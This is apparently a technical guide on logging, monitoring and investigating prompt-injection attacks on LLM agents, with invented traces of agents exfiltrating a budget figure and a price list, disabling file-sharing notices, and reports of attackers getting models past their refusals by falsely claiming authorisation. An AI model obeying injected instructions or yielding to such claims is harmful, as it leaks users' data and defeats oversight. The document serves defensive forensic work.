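Before the move, the conventions defined eight operations, including chat, retrieval and running a tool, but none for filtering. Developers could record a classifier's work only as an ordinary model call or under a custom name. Several groups have since proposed or built a dedicated guardrail span.

Microsoft's tracing library includes a guardrail span, which records a filter's check. The span should be a child of the step the filter protects, so a check on the assembled context sits under the model call and a check on an outgoing email sits under the tool call. If several filters protect the same step, each gets its own span. This helps investigators find unprotected routes by looking for tool calls with no guardrail span beneath them, though in some cases the filter may have run without being recorded.

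Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* requires a target (the kind of text or action the filter inspected) and a decision. Optional fields include the reason, the versions of the filter and its policy, whether the filter changed the text, and a hash of the text for "forensic correlation". Individual detections go into separate entries called findings. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires a category and a severity for each finding, and allows a risk score between 0 and 1. There is no field for the threshold. A team that has kept every old policy could look it up by policy version, but recording the threshold next to the score is safer.

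The design requires the developer to supply a decision when the span opens, before the filter has finished. In the example code that decision is "allow", and the program changes it to "deny" if the filter finds something. If the filter crashed before that change, the span might still say "allow". An investigator should therefore check spans marked "allow" for errors, or a developer could avoid the problem by writing the entry only after the evaluation.

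*0033 Observability*, a proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project for software that connects AI agents to tools, takes a narrower approach. It specifies a span for the rule that determined the outcome and makes spans for the other rules optional. The single span is enough to explain a block, but an attack that got through is harder to explain because the investigator needs to know about every rule that inspected it and did not flag it.

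NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a library for adding filters (which it calls "rails") to an application, produces a span for each rail that runs. It has two engines. The default engine rebuilds the spans from an internal log after the request is complete, so a request that crashes halfway may leave none. The experimental engine writes spans during the request. According to NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, it sets a field named `rail.stop` to true when a rail blocks a request and omits the field when the rail lets it pass. A search for `rail.stop = false` would therefore find none of the passes. To find them, an analyst has to look for rail spans that lack the field and check that the rail finished without an error.

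The spans in NVIDIA's reference have no standard field for a score or threshold. The experimental engine records a rail's reason only when the rail blocks something and content capture is on, so when a rail misses an attack, the record contains little more than the rail's name and running time. The library silently discards spans if the developer hasn't configured a component to receive them, and one of its methods for running the rails separately from the main model never produces any.

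### A trace with two filters

Here is an invented trace of the budget email attack. The classifier checked all ten retrieved emails, but the table includes only its check of the hostile one.

| Step | Part of | Seconds | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | None | 0.0–6.1 | Employee 118, session 31, request for a summary of the budget messages |
| 2. Mailbox search | Request | 0.1–0.4 | Ten emails, with the text and hash of each |
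| 3. First model call | Request | 0.5–3.2 | Model and system prompt versions, temperature, full context; output is a call to the email tool |
| 4. Input classifier, version 3.2 | First model call | 0.5–0.6 | Seventh email; score 0.41; threshold 0.80; verdict "allow"; text passed to the model |
| 5. Email tool | Request | 3.3–4.1 | Outside address, budget figure in the body; result "sent" |
| 6. Data loss filter, version 9 | Email tool | 3.3–3.4 | Body of the outgoing email; score 0.91; threshold 0.85; verdict "block"; no action, filter set to report only |
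| 7. Second model call | Request | 4.2–6.0 | An ordinary-looking summary |

The classifier missed the attack. The data loss filter recognised the confidential figure and reached its verdict 0.7 seconds before the tool reported the email as sent, but someone had set it to report only. Setting it to block would have stopped this email, whereas retraining the classifier would take longer and might not work.

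With only the default fields, the record would omit the employee's request, the emails, the outside address and probably both filters. An analyst could still see that a request had used the email tool, but not that the employee had asked only for a summary. Even the full trace doesn't prove that the seventh email caused the tool call, because the model received nine other emails at the same time.

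### What the cloud providers record

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, keeps two separate records, one of which is a log of the request and response in each model call. This log is off by default. Even when it is on, it covers only calls through one of Bedrock's access points, so an application that uses another, `bedrock-mantle`, leaves no entries. Requests larger than 100 KB, roughly 100,000 characters of English, go to separate file storage if the company has set it up. An attacker could push a request over that size by padding an email, so the company should set up the storage in advance.

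The other record is the guardrail trace, which a developer can request with each call. It includes the number of characters the filter inspected and the total number of characters. In AWS's example, the filter inspected 39 of 72 characters because the developer had marked only one of two sentences for checking. These counts can show that the filter missed part of the text, even if nobody saved the text.

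They may not reveal everything, though. AWS states that a guardrail attached in this way doesn't evaluate the results that tools return or the arguments that the model writes for them. An assistant that fetches mail through a tool would therefore receive a hostile email the guardrail never inspected. The developer can send the text to the guardrail separately, and should record that check as its own step.

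AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) explains that, by default, the response includes only content that the guardrail detected, so text that passes leaves little record. Its example of a harmless text has an empty assessment. A "full" setting adds entries for most filters that detected nothing. The attack filter reports its confidence as none, low, medium or high rather than as a number. With the full setting, an investigator could recognise some near misses, such as an attack rated low confidence that passed a filter set to block only medium and above. The same service gives an exact score and threshold for its check of whether an answer agrees with its source documents.

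AWS's response also has a field for why the model stopped, but its value is the same whether the guardrail blocked an answer or only masked a name in it. The trace shows which happened, but it also contains the unmasked values, so AWS advises developers to treat it as sensitive and keep it apart from ordinary logs.

Google's filter service, Model Armor, writes spans for the request and the response. Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans* lists the decision, the reason, the filters the text violated and the name of the template, which is the set of filters and thresholds in use. It lists no score, threshold or template version. If a request contains a kind of data that Model Armor doesn't support, the span records an error, so an investigator can distinguish a request the filter couldn't inspect from one it approved.

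Google Cloud's *Configure logging* describes two settings that can supply some of the missing information. One logs prompts and responses along with the evaluation results. The other logs every time someone creates, changes or deletes a template. The second log can help an investigator work out which thresholds applied on the day of the attack, if it was already on.

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a developer can record a filter's decisions with the guardrail span described above. In Microsoft's example, the span wraps a check by Azure Content Safety. The application's own code fills in the decision and the findings, so the record contains whatever that code copies from the filter's reply. Recording the inspected text is again opt-in.

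### The cost of sampling

Traces take up space, so many companies keep only a random sample of them. A 1% sample of a million requests is enough to estimate how long a typical request takes, but investigating an attack may depend on a single request, which the sample would probably leave out.

If a company keeps a random 1% of traces, it has a 1% chance of keeping the trace of any particular attack. If an attacker makes 50 attempts, the company has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of keeping at least one of those traces. That chance reaches 95% at 299 attempts.

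Even if a sample includes some of an attacker's attempts, they may all be failures. Suppose an attacker fails 506 times and then succeeds, which is about average for the teams that beat the LLM judge in the email contest. A 1% sample would almost certainly include at least one of the failures, and about five on average, but it would have only a 1% chance of including the success. The company would probably know that someone had been attacking it but have no record of the attack that worked.

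Some systems wait until a request is complete before deciding whether to keep its trace, so they can keep every trace with an error or a block. But a rule that selects only for errors and blocks discards most of the attacks that the filters allowed, which are the ones needed to investigate a miss. A better rule would also keep the trace of every request in which the assistant did something with outside effects, such as sending an email or loading an address it had never used before.

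Another option in OpenTelemetry's conventions is for software to hand the text of every model call to the application for storage. OpenTelemetry recommends doing this whether or not the trace is in the sample. The company can then discard 99% of the spans and still have all the text. The reference to the text is normally stored on the span and would be lost with it, so the application should also store the request's identifier and time with the text so that people can find it.

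Storing all of the text may cost less than people expect. The 6,200 tokens in the invented trace are about 25 KB of English, so 10,000 such requests a day would produce 250 MB, or about 91 GB a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. At that volume, privacy is a stronger reason than storage cost to limit what the company keeps. A service with a billion requests a day also has a storage problem.

### Detecting changes to the log

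Someone who breaks into a company's systems may edit the logs to hide what they did, and an employee who set a filter to report only might be tempted to do the same. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable. Each log entry gets a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the entries and H is the hash function, the log stores

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃),

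and so on. Suppose someone later changes the outside address in the second entry. When an investigator recomputes the chain, h₂ comes out different from the stored value, and so does every hash after it. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

A hash chain alone doesn't stop an intruder who can rewrite the whole log, because the method for computing the hashes is public. The intruder can change an entry and recompute the hashes from that point on. The company has to copy the latest hash at intervals to a place the intruder can't alter, such as another firm's server. If it does this every hour, an intruder can still rewrite entries made since the last copy, but changes to earlier entries will conflict with a saved hash. The company can also use the saved hashes to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end of the log, which leaves a shorter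 but valid chain.

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the last copy of the hash, but not that the entries were true when the application wrote them. If the application logs "allow" for a classifier that never ran, or a wrong clock puts wrong times into the log, the chain is still valid.

Chaining can also conflict with privacy rules that require a company to delete personal data, because removing an email from an entry changes that entry's hash. Companies usually solve this by storing the email elsewhere and putting only its hash in the log. They can then delete the email without breaking the chain, although the investigator loses the text.

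Chaining can't detect events that the application never logged, but an independent count sometimes can. If the application sent 10,412 emails to the classifier in a day and the classifier's log has 10,398 entries, someone needs to account for the other 14.

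## Noticing that an attack has succeeded

A complete record of an attack is useful only if someone has a reason to open it. A filter can raise an alert when it blocks a malicious email, but when it misses one, it logs "allow", as it does for a harmless email. A chart of blocked requests would therefore look the same on a day with no attacks as on a day when every attack got through. To notice a missed attack, a company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the filter that missed it.

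Ordinary network monitoring rarely provides evidence that an attack has succeeded. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker manipulating a chatbot into revealing another user's data. On the network, this looks like any other request that completed normally.

### Unusual actions and blocked requests

The most direct evidence that an attack has succeeded is what the application did after the model read the hostile text. An alert triggered when the application contacts an address for the first time would catch the budget email attack, however innocent the hostile email looked. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend learning the normal sequences of tool calls and volumes of document searches, and raising an alert when a session departs from them.

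A blocked outbound request is also strong evidence of an attack. If the browser refuses to load an image from an unknown server, that image leaks nothing, but if hostile text caused the model to write the image's address, the attack got past every earlier filter. A company that records the block only as a success may miss the attacker's next attempt, which could use a permitted domain, as EchoLeak did.

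In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared monitors that judge an agent's actions with monitors that judge the text it receives. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, of which 2,828 involve prompt injection. To make those 2,828, they took recorded runs up to the point where an agent had just read a hostile instruction, then used a language model to write the rest. In some versions the agent obeyed the instruction, and in others it refused and finished the user's task.

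AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the injection transcripts, monitors that judged actions reached an AUC of 0.99, while monitors that judged content reached 0.52. The content monitors did so poorly partly because the harmless transcripts also contain hostile instructions, so recognising the instruction doesn't separate the two groups. The test is still fair for this purpose, because the company wants to know which attacks worked.

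Monitoring an assistant's actions doesn't help when the harm is in the answer itself, as in most jailbreaks, or when the action looks routine. If an attacker gets the assistant to email a false invoice to a supplier the company writes to every day, neither the email tool nor the address is unusual.

The alert may also come too late. In one of the benchmark's examples, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first flag falls between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. The median window was two messages in the injection transcripts and ten in attacks split over several requests. All the monitors were poor at flagging within even the longer window. A flag at message 71 would earn no credit because the data would already be gone, but an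 investigation could still begin that day.

### Marker strings and decoys

A marker string, often called a canary, is random text that a developer plants where users should never see it. For example, the system prompt might contain 32 random characters. If they appear in an answer, the model has revealed part of its instructions. A simple text search can find the string, and false alarms are very unlikely because nobody would write it by chance. The search has to cover tool arguments and web addresses as well as answers, since the EchoLeak attack hid its data in an image address.

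A company can protect its documents in a similar way by planting a fake customer record with an email address that it uses nowhere else. Any message to that address suggests that someone has copied the record, even if they took it by a route the company doesn't log. IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* describes a version for networks, in which a company sends all traffic for its unused internal addresses to one place and investigates anything that scans them.

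Decoys work better against large thefts than small ones. Suppose a company hides 10 decoys among 200 real files. An attack that copies 20 files at random has about a 64% chance of taking at least one decoy, but an attack that copies one file has only about a 5% chance. A text search also misses a marker that the model has translated, encoded or sent out one character at a time. Decoys can also cause false alarms that random strings in a system prompt don't, because an assistant may retrieve a decoy when an employee asks a legitimate question.

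### Disagreement between filters

A second filter can reveal attacks that the first one missed if the two fail for different reasons. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four older open models. Four used signals from inside the model, such as its activations, and the fifth measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model.

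In tests on Llama-3, an internal detector called MTK caught an average of 74% of attacks across twelve families, compared with 23% for a perplexity check, with both set to a 5% false positive rate. But in one family, MTK caught only 0.2% of attacks, while the perplexity check caught all of them. Neither could replace the other, but a company could run both and review the texts on which they disagreed.

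Comparing two filters also gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm that filter A flagged 60 attacks and filter B flagged 50, with 40 in common. B caught 40 of A's 60, or two thirds. If the filters' misses are independent, B also caught about two thirds of all the attacks, so there were about 50 ÷ ⅔, or 75. The filters found 70 different attacks between them, so about five got past both. If the filters tend to miss the same kinds of attack, this estimate is too low, and reviewing the cases where they disagree won't reveal the attacks that both missed.

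### Scores just below the threshold

A single filter's scores can sometimes reveal attacks it missed. On Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK caught 11% of the same attack family at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. The other 89% of the attacks therefore scored just below the first threshold, in a narrow band that contained only 2.2% of harmless prompts.

In an application with 10,000 harmless prompts a day, about 220 would normally fall in that band. If an attacker sent 200 such attacks in a day, the count would nearly double and trigger a simple alert on the number of near misses. A single hostile email would not trigger it, nor would attacks that score far below the threshold, such as the budget email, which scored 0.41 against a threshold of 0.80.

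### Repeated attempts and outside reports

An attacker who is blocked often tries again. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a spike in refusals followed by completed requests as a classic sign of a jailbreak in progress. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a break-in that the security firm Gambit studied. Claude refused to continue because it had recognised a live production system and had no confirmation that the user was authorised. The attacker then opened a new session, claimed to have permission for a security test and repeated the request, and Claude complied.

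A monitor that treated each session separately would have recorded a refusal in one and a permitted security test in the other. To detect the attack, it would need to link the sessions by account or target. It would also need to identify the model's own refusals, which don't come from a filter and may appear only in the text of its answers. Honest users can produce the same pattern. A pharmacist whose question about overdoses is wrongly blocked will probably reword it until it gets through, so a reviewer has to read what the user finally got.

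A block can also come after the damage is done. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how the research group OALABS analyzed more than 1,000 sessions from one attacker. Most of the policy blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from data that the agents had already helped steal. Anyone reviewing such a block should therefore read the account's earlier sessions, including those that triggered no alerts.

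People can report attacks that no automated check was designed to detect. CoSAI recommends collecting user complaints and alerts from vendors. For example, an employee may notice a strange message in their sent mail. But the victim of an attack like EchoLeak has little to notice, and a user who has successfully jailbroken the model has no reason to report it. In the OALABS case, the report came from the owner of a server that the attacker had broken into and was using to run the agents.

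Reports from outside researchers, like those on EchoLeak and ShareLeak, show that a weakness exists but not whether anyone else has used it. The company has to search its own records to find out.

### Prompt logs from attackers

Real attackers often write ordinary requests. On 4 August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from AI tools on attackers' machines, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that Talos found no sophisticated encoding or tricks. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied.

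One operator wanted to send test messages to tens of millions of addresses, many of which seemed to come from other companies' customer lists. The model objected that this was close to phishing. When the operator claimed that the people were former users of his site, the model dropped the objection and suggested an innocent explanation for the lists' names. Another attacker saved a claim of authorisation in the assistant's long-term memory, where it applied to every later session. A monitor that read only the user's new messages would miss that claim.

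The models did not always comply. Some required a written scope for the test or a link to a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays people to find flaws. One attacker who met resistance switched to a model without such restrictions and completed the work there. The first provider's logs would then contain a refusal but no record of what followed.

These findings are a problem for classifiers, because legitimate security testers also claim to have permission. Blocking every such claim would stop legitimate testing, and the words alone don't show who is lying. A monitor needs outside evidence, such as confirmation from the target that it hired the tester.

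The sample has limits. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos obtained the logs because the attackers had exposed them online by mistake, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented. Biasini does not give the number of logs and describes the share of requests that succeeded only as "most of the time." Talos acknowledges that some of the users may have been genuine testers. The logs also come mainly from people directing AI tools themselves, so they provide little evidence about indirect injection, where the attacker never talks to the model.

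The OALABS and Gambit cases support the main finding, since those attackers also got past refusals by claiming their work was authorised. The three sets of logs are good evidence that a plain lie often works, but weak evidence that advanced techniques are rare, because attackers who can use such techniques are probably also better at hiding their logs.

### How many alerts are real

Each of these signals also occurs in harmless traffic, which is far more common than attacks. Suppose an application receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and a monitor catches 90% of the attacks but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. It produces 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones (1% of 999,900), so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

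| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, the alerts in the first row take about 840 hours to review and those in the last row about 16. A team facing 840 hours of alerts would start closing them without reading them, and would then miss some of the 90 as well.

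A production system that flags little traffic can still produce mostly false alerts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak defence that Anthropic tested on live traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier version. At 0.05%, a million requests would produce 500 alerts. Even if 90 of them were real attacks, the other 410, or 82%, would be false.

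The table keeps the catch rate at 90%, but raising a threshold to reduce false positives usually lowers the catch rate. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK's average catch rate on Llama-3 fell from 74% to 17% when they tightened the false positive rate from 5% to 1%. The false positive rate measured in testing may also not hold in use. When the team set MTK's threshold for a 5% false positive rate on curated instructions, it flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. A company should therefore set the threshold using its own recent traffic.

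A second check on flagged requests can reduce false alerts with a smaller increase in missed attacks. In one version of Anthropic's system, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier that used roughly three times as much compute. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, describes a similar system at OpenAI for biology requests, in which a fast topic classifier is followed by a reasoning model.

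Suppose the first check flags 95% of attacks and 10% of harmless requests. The second then confirms 95% of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 0.1% of the harmless requests. Together they produce 90 true alerts and 100 false ones, which matches the last row of the table. The 0.1% must be the second check's error rate on harmless requests that the first has already flagged. These look the most suspicious, so a rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too low.

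Companies can also find more attacks by choosing which traffic to review. CoSAI recommends that people check a sample of high-risk operations. In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain an attack only about one time in ten. Suppose that 50 of the 100 attacks ended with an email to a new address, and that the application sent 5,000 such emails. A random sample of 1,000 of those emails would include about ten attacks.

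### Checking stored traffic again

A check on stored traffic can take hours, so it doesn't need to be as fast as a filter that runs before the model answers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, points out that rerunning the production classifier on its own logs won't find what it missed. It suggests using a larger model for the offline check, for instance the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma after a small version of Llama Guard in production. It doesn't report how many more attacks this finds.

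If the 25,323 emails used to measure recall in the email contest had been in a company's archive, rescoring them with the updated text classifier would have found about 2,000 more than the original did. The slower LLM judge would have found about 10,000 more. By then the emails would have done their damage, but the company could look for victims and withdraw copies still in other mailboxes.

An update can also make a classifier worse at catching other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples that MTK uses for comparison with examples resembling the attack family it kept missing. On Llama-3, its catch rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, both figures fell, with the average for the other eleven going from 47% to 10%. The team should therefore keep the old scores in the archive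 when it adds the new ones, because a text that only the old version flags may still be an attack.

Rescoring works only on text the company still has. If it deletes messages after 30 days and a better classifier becomes available 45 days after an attack, the messages from that attack are gone. The archive also has to contain the full text the model read, because a classifier can't find a hostile sentence missing from a shortened copy.

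### Monitoring sessions and accounts

Rescoring messages one at a time won't find an attack split across several of them, so a monitor has to consider the messages together. A company might have a language model summarise every conversation, then give all of an account's summaries to a second model. This takes less compute than rereading everything, but a summary such as "helped with network administration" could hide a break-in. Pramod and colleagues tested a method in which one model quotes passages from the transcript and another scores the quotes, which keeps more of the original wording.

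Attackers also divide their work between sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and broke the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks for such connections across accounts while requests are still arriving. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It adds the request to the cluster with the nearest centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, or a new request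 is very suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and assesses whether they belong to one attack.

A test of the cluster monitor used attacks in which one model divided a hacking exercise among other agents, each with a limited view of the task. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier ones. The cluster monitor detected them about 30% earlier, measured in the attacker's turns, and added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. In two more months of testing by a red team, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of them on several accounts.

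The simulated traffic contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, compared with about 10,000 in the base-rate example. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, so it would probably be smaller for a large public service.

Clustering by meaning also has limits. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested an earlier monitor that looked for harmful groups of requests across conversations, and found that split attacks still often got past it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that no monitor can reliably stop such attacks while rarely blocking legitimate requests if attackers can learn from each refusal and keep opening accounts that the service can't link. It suggests stronger identity checks or a cost for each new account.

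A company's internal assistant has an advantage here because each employee normally has one verified account, but that doesn't help if an attacker takes over the account. The attacker in the OALABS case used a copy of Claude Code that had belonged to a software developer, and had archived other stolen copies. A monitor that only added up suspicious requests would attribute them to the developer, but one that also compared them with the developer's earlier work might detect the change.

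## Reconstructing the path of an attack

An alert usually identifies a single event, such as a file sent to an outside address. To explain it, an investigator works back to the injection point, where the hostile text came in. The actions the text caused form the attack chain. An agent often continues its user's task while following the attacker's instructions, so the log mixes actions from both, and most of the investigator's work is separating them.

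### Timelines and dependency graphs

A timeline lists events in the order they happened. A dependency graph links each event to the earlier events that supplied information it used or influenced the decision to act. Suppose an agent reads an order number from a ticket, updates a calendar, and then looks up the order. The lookup depends on the ticket but not on the calendar update, although both came before it.

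Security analysts already use such graphs to investigate break-ins on ordinary computers. As *Minos* (2026) describes, software builds the graph from the operating system's records. In backward tracing, the analyst starts from an event that an intrusion detector flagged and follows the links back to the attacker's entry point. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that analysts can also follow the graph forward to find what else the attack affected.

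In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked with the security team of a large internet company and identified two main obstacles to using these graphs in practice. Chains break where a link is missing, and dependencies can "explode", so that an event leads back to more earlier events than anyone can check.

LLM agents make the second problem worse because the model receives its whole context every time it runs, so each action could in principle depend on everything before it. A log of eight lines has 28 pairs of earlier and later lines, and a graph linking every pair would contain no more information than the timeline. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on recording what agents do, therefore never counts order alone as a link.

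They also grade links by whether the software recorded them as it ran, a person or model inferred them afterwards, or the agent declared them when explaining its reasons. Declared links are the weakest, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use.

### A support agent sends a file

Suppose a company's LLM support agent can read tickets, look up orders, issue refunds and share files. Anyone can open a ticket. Ticket 4471 contains an ordinary complaint about a double charge, followed by a paragraph written to look like an internal support procedure. The invented log below shows what happened next.

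| Line | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:00 | Employee 52 asks the agent to check whether the customer in ticket 4471 paid twice, refund any duplicate charge and reply |
| 2 | 10:02:03 | Agent reads ticket 4471 |
| 3 | 10:02:07 | Agent looks up order 8830 and finds two charges of $40 |
| 4 | 10:02:11 | Agent searches the company's files and finds `partner-prices.xlsx` |
| 5 | 10:02:15 | Agent refunds $40 on order 8830 |
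| 6 | 10:02:18 | Agent turns off file-sharing notices |
| 7 | 10:02:22 | Agent sends `partner-prices.xlsx` to an outside address |
| 8 | 10:02:26 | Agent tells the customer about the refund |

Line 7 triggered an alert because the agent had never sent that file outside the company before. The log is misleading when read as a timeline. The file went out seven seconds after the refund, and the agent's last search was of the company's own file store. An analyst who linked each line to the one before it would get a chain from the order to the file search, the refund, the notices and the leak, and might spend hours examining the refund tool.

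To build the dependency graph, the analyst looks for what each line depended on. Some links come from comparing values, such as an order number that appears in both the ticket and the lookup. Others come from the short reason the agent recorded before each tool call.

| Line | Depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | The request names the ticket |
| 3 | 1, 2 | The request asks about charges, and the order number is in the ticket |
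| 4 | 2 | The agent's recorded reason mentions a procedure in the ticket |
| 5 | 1, 3 | The request asks for a refund, and the amount is in the order |
| 6 | 2 | The agent's recorded reason mentions the same procedure |
| 7 | 2, 4 | The address is in the ticket, and the search found the file |
| 8 | 1, 5 | The request asks for a reply, and the refund had gone through |

The graph has 11 links instead of 28. Tracing backward from line 7 leads to lines 4 and 2, and from there to line 1. This trace leaves out the order lookup, the refund and the reply, although they happened in the same half minute.

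The trace leads back to the employee, who asked the agent to read the ticket. To find the injection point, the analyst needs to know where the agent departed from that request. Reading the ticket was part of the task, but searching for a price list was not. The hostile text therefore came in with the result of line 2, so that line is the injection point and the ticket is the injection source.

The backward trace doesn't include line 6 because the file would have gone out whether or not the notices were on. The analyst finds line 6 by tracing forward from line 2, again setting aside whatever the employee asked for. The attack chain is therefore lines 4, 6 and 7. Without the forward trace, the company might leave the notices off.

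### What each filter received

With the path known, the analyst can check what each filter received along it.

| Filter | What it received | Record | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The employee's request | Score 0.02, threshold 0.80, "allow" | Uncovered route: it never received the ticket |
| Tool permission check | The call in line 7 | "Allow", recipient is the ticket's contact | Misplaced trust: the attacker filled in the contact field |
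| Data loss filter | The 48-character note sent with the file | "Allow" | Mismatched text: it did not inspect the spreadsheet |
| Output filter | The reply in line 8 | "Allow" | None: the reply was harmless |

Every filter recorded "allow", and none misclassified the text it received. The graph also shows which filters could have stopped the attack early. Only a check on the ticket itself could have prevented line 4, while the permission check and the data loss filter could act only at line 7.

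### Other sessions that read the ticket

The same ticket may have reached other employees' sessions. A search of the retrieval records for the ticket number finds six sessions. The attacker added the false procedure in an edit at 09:40, and the stored hashes show that two sessions retrieved the earlier, harmless version. The other four, including the session above, retrieved the version with the false procedure.

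In the first of those three, the agent only summarised the complaint. In the second, it sent the same price list to the same address that afternoon. The alert did not trigger again because it only triggers the first time a file leaves the company. In the third, the agent was writing a weekly report on open tickets and included the procedure in its own words. Any agent that later reads the report may follow the procedure without opening ticket 4471, and a search for the ticket's number or hash won't find those sessions.

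The forward trace therefore has to continue through whatever the agents wrote. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include this step in Agent-BOM, the audit method they present in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*. An audit starts at a suspicious item, traces back to its origin and forward to its effects, and applies rules to decide whether the path is a violation. In one of their four test scenarios, someone altered a message between two agents, and the audit followed the changed task through the second agent to a third. They warn that the audit's graph will be incomplete if the software doesn't log how it assembled the context, used memory or passed messages.

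Reworded text is harder to trace than copied text. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tracing tool that looks for a planted marker, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning, first in the whole document and then passage by passage. Its benchmark included 200 cases where outside text reached a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found all 60 cases where the main evidence was a marker or shared wording, and 75 of the 85 where it was similar meaning. It also raised 16 false alarms in 200 cases where outside text did not reach a sensitive action, mostly when the output was on the same topic as the source or repeated something the model already knew.

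### How AgentTracer works

The analyst in the invented case had to judge what each log line depended on and what the employee had authorised. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), designed for indirect prompt injection, automates both judgements. Someone first has to tell it what the harmful event was. It then finds the matching tool call in the log and the user request that preceded it, and analyses only the lines between them. If several calls match, it tries the newest first and works back until it finds a complete attack.

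AgentTracer then builds a graph of the agent's decisions. A language model reads the reasoning that the agent recorded before each tool call and extracts the information the decision relied on, the intended operation and the expected result. AgentTracer matches each decision to a successful tool call and discards failed calls, since they carried out no part of the attack. The graph's nodes are the user's request and the items that tool calls retrieved, created or changed. Each link is an operation, connecting the item a decision relied on to the item the operation produced.

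The next step is to work out the scope of what the user authorised. AgentTracer divides the request into tasks and assigns each to one of 11 kinds of operation, such as reading, deleting or sending. Users leave a lot unsaid in their requests, so a knowledge base specifies the supporting steps each kind of operation normally needs, what the agent may do if a step fails, which targets are acceptable and what to check. In one example, a user wants a summary of a payroll file sent to an auditor if the total exceeds $1 million. The scope includes finding and reading the file, but limits the recipient to that auditor and the content to the summary.

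Sometimes the user points the agent to a document for missing details. If the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, the agent may take the payee and the amount from that file, but no new tasks.

AgentTracer compares each decision with each authorised task using three checks. The action check tests whether the operation is the task itself or a permitted supporting step. The target check tests whether it involves the right file, person or account. The constraint check covers amounts, conditions and required confirmations. A decision fits a task if it fails none of the checks that apply, and AgentTracer marks it as a deviation if it fits no authorised task.

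In the support case, turning off the notices fails the action check. Searching might count as a supporting step, but a price list is the wrong target. Line 7 fails because of what the message contained, since the agent was allowed to message the customer about the refund. The $40 refund passes all three checks, but a $400 refund would violate the constraint.

Finally, AgentTracer follows the deviations backward from the harmful event until it finds no earlier one. If the path begins at outside content, AgentTracer reports that content as the injection source and the log line that brought it in as the injection point. Otherwise, it does not attribute the event to injection.

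### How well AgentTracer works

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, 300 from each of two benchmarks. They mixed the logs with five months of ordinary activity, made up of 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 background tool calls. AgentTracer identified the exact injection point in 565 of the 600 attacks (94.17%). Of the tool calls it reported as part of an attack, 93.56% did belong to it (the path precision). It recovered 90.25% of the attacks' tool calls. The attacks averaged about three calls each, so it missed roughly one call for every three or four attacks.

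In one attack the paper describes, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. Hostile text on the release page causes the agent to also register the attacker's access key and later clear its working memory. An investigator who starts from the cleared memory and misses the call that registered the key would leave the attacker with access to the repository.

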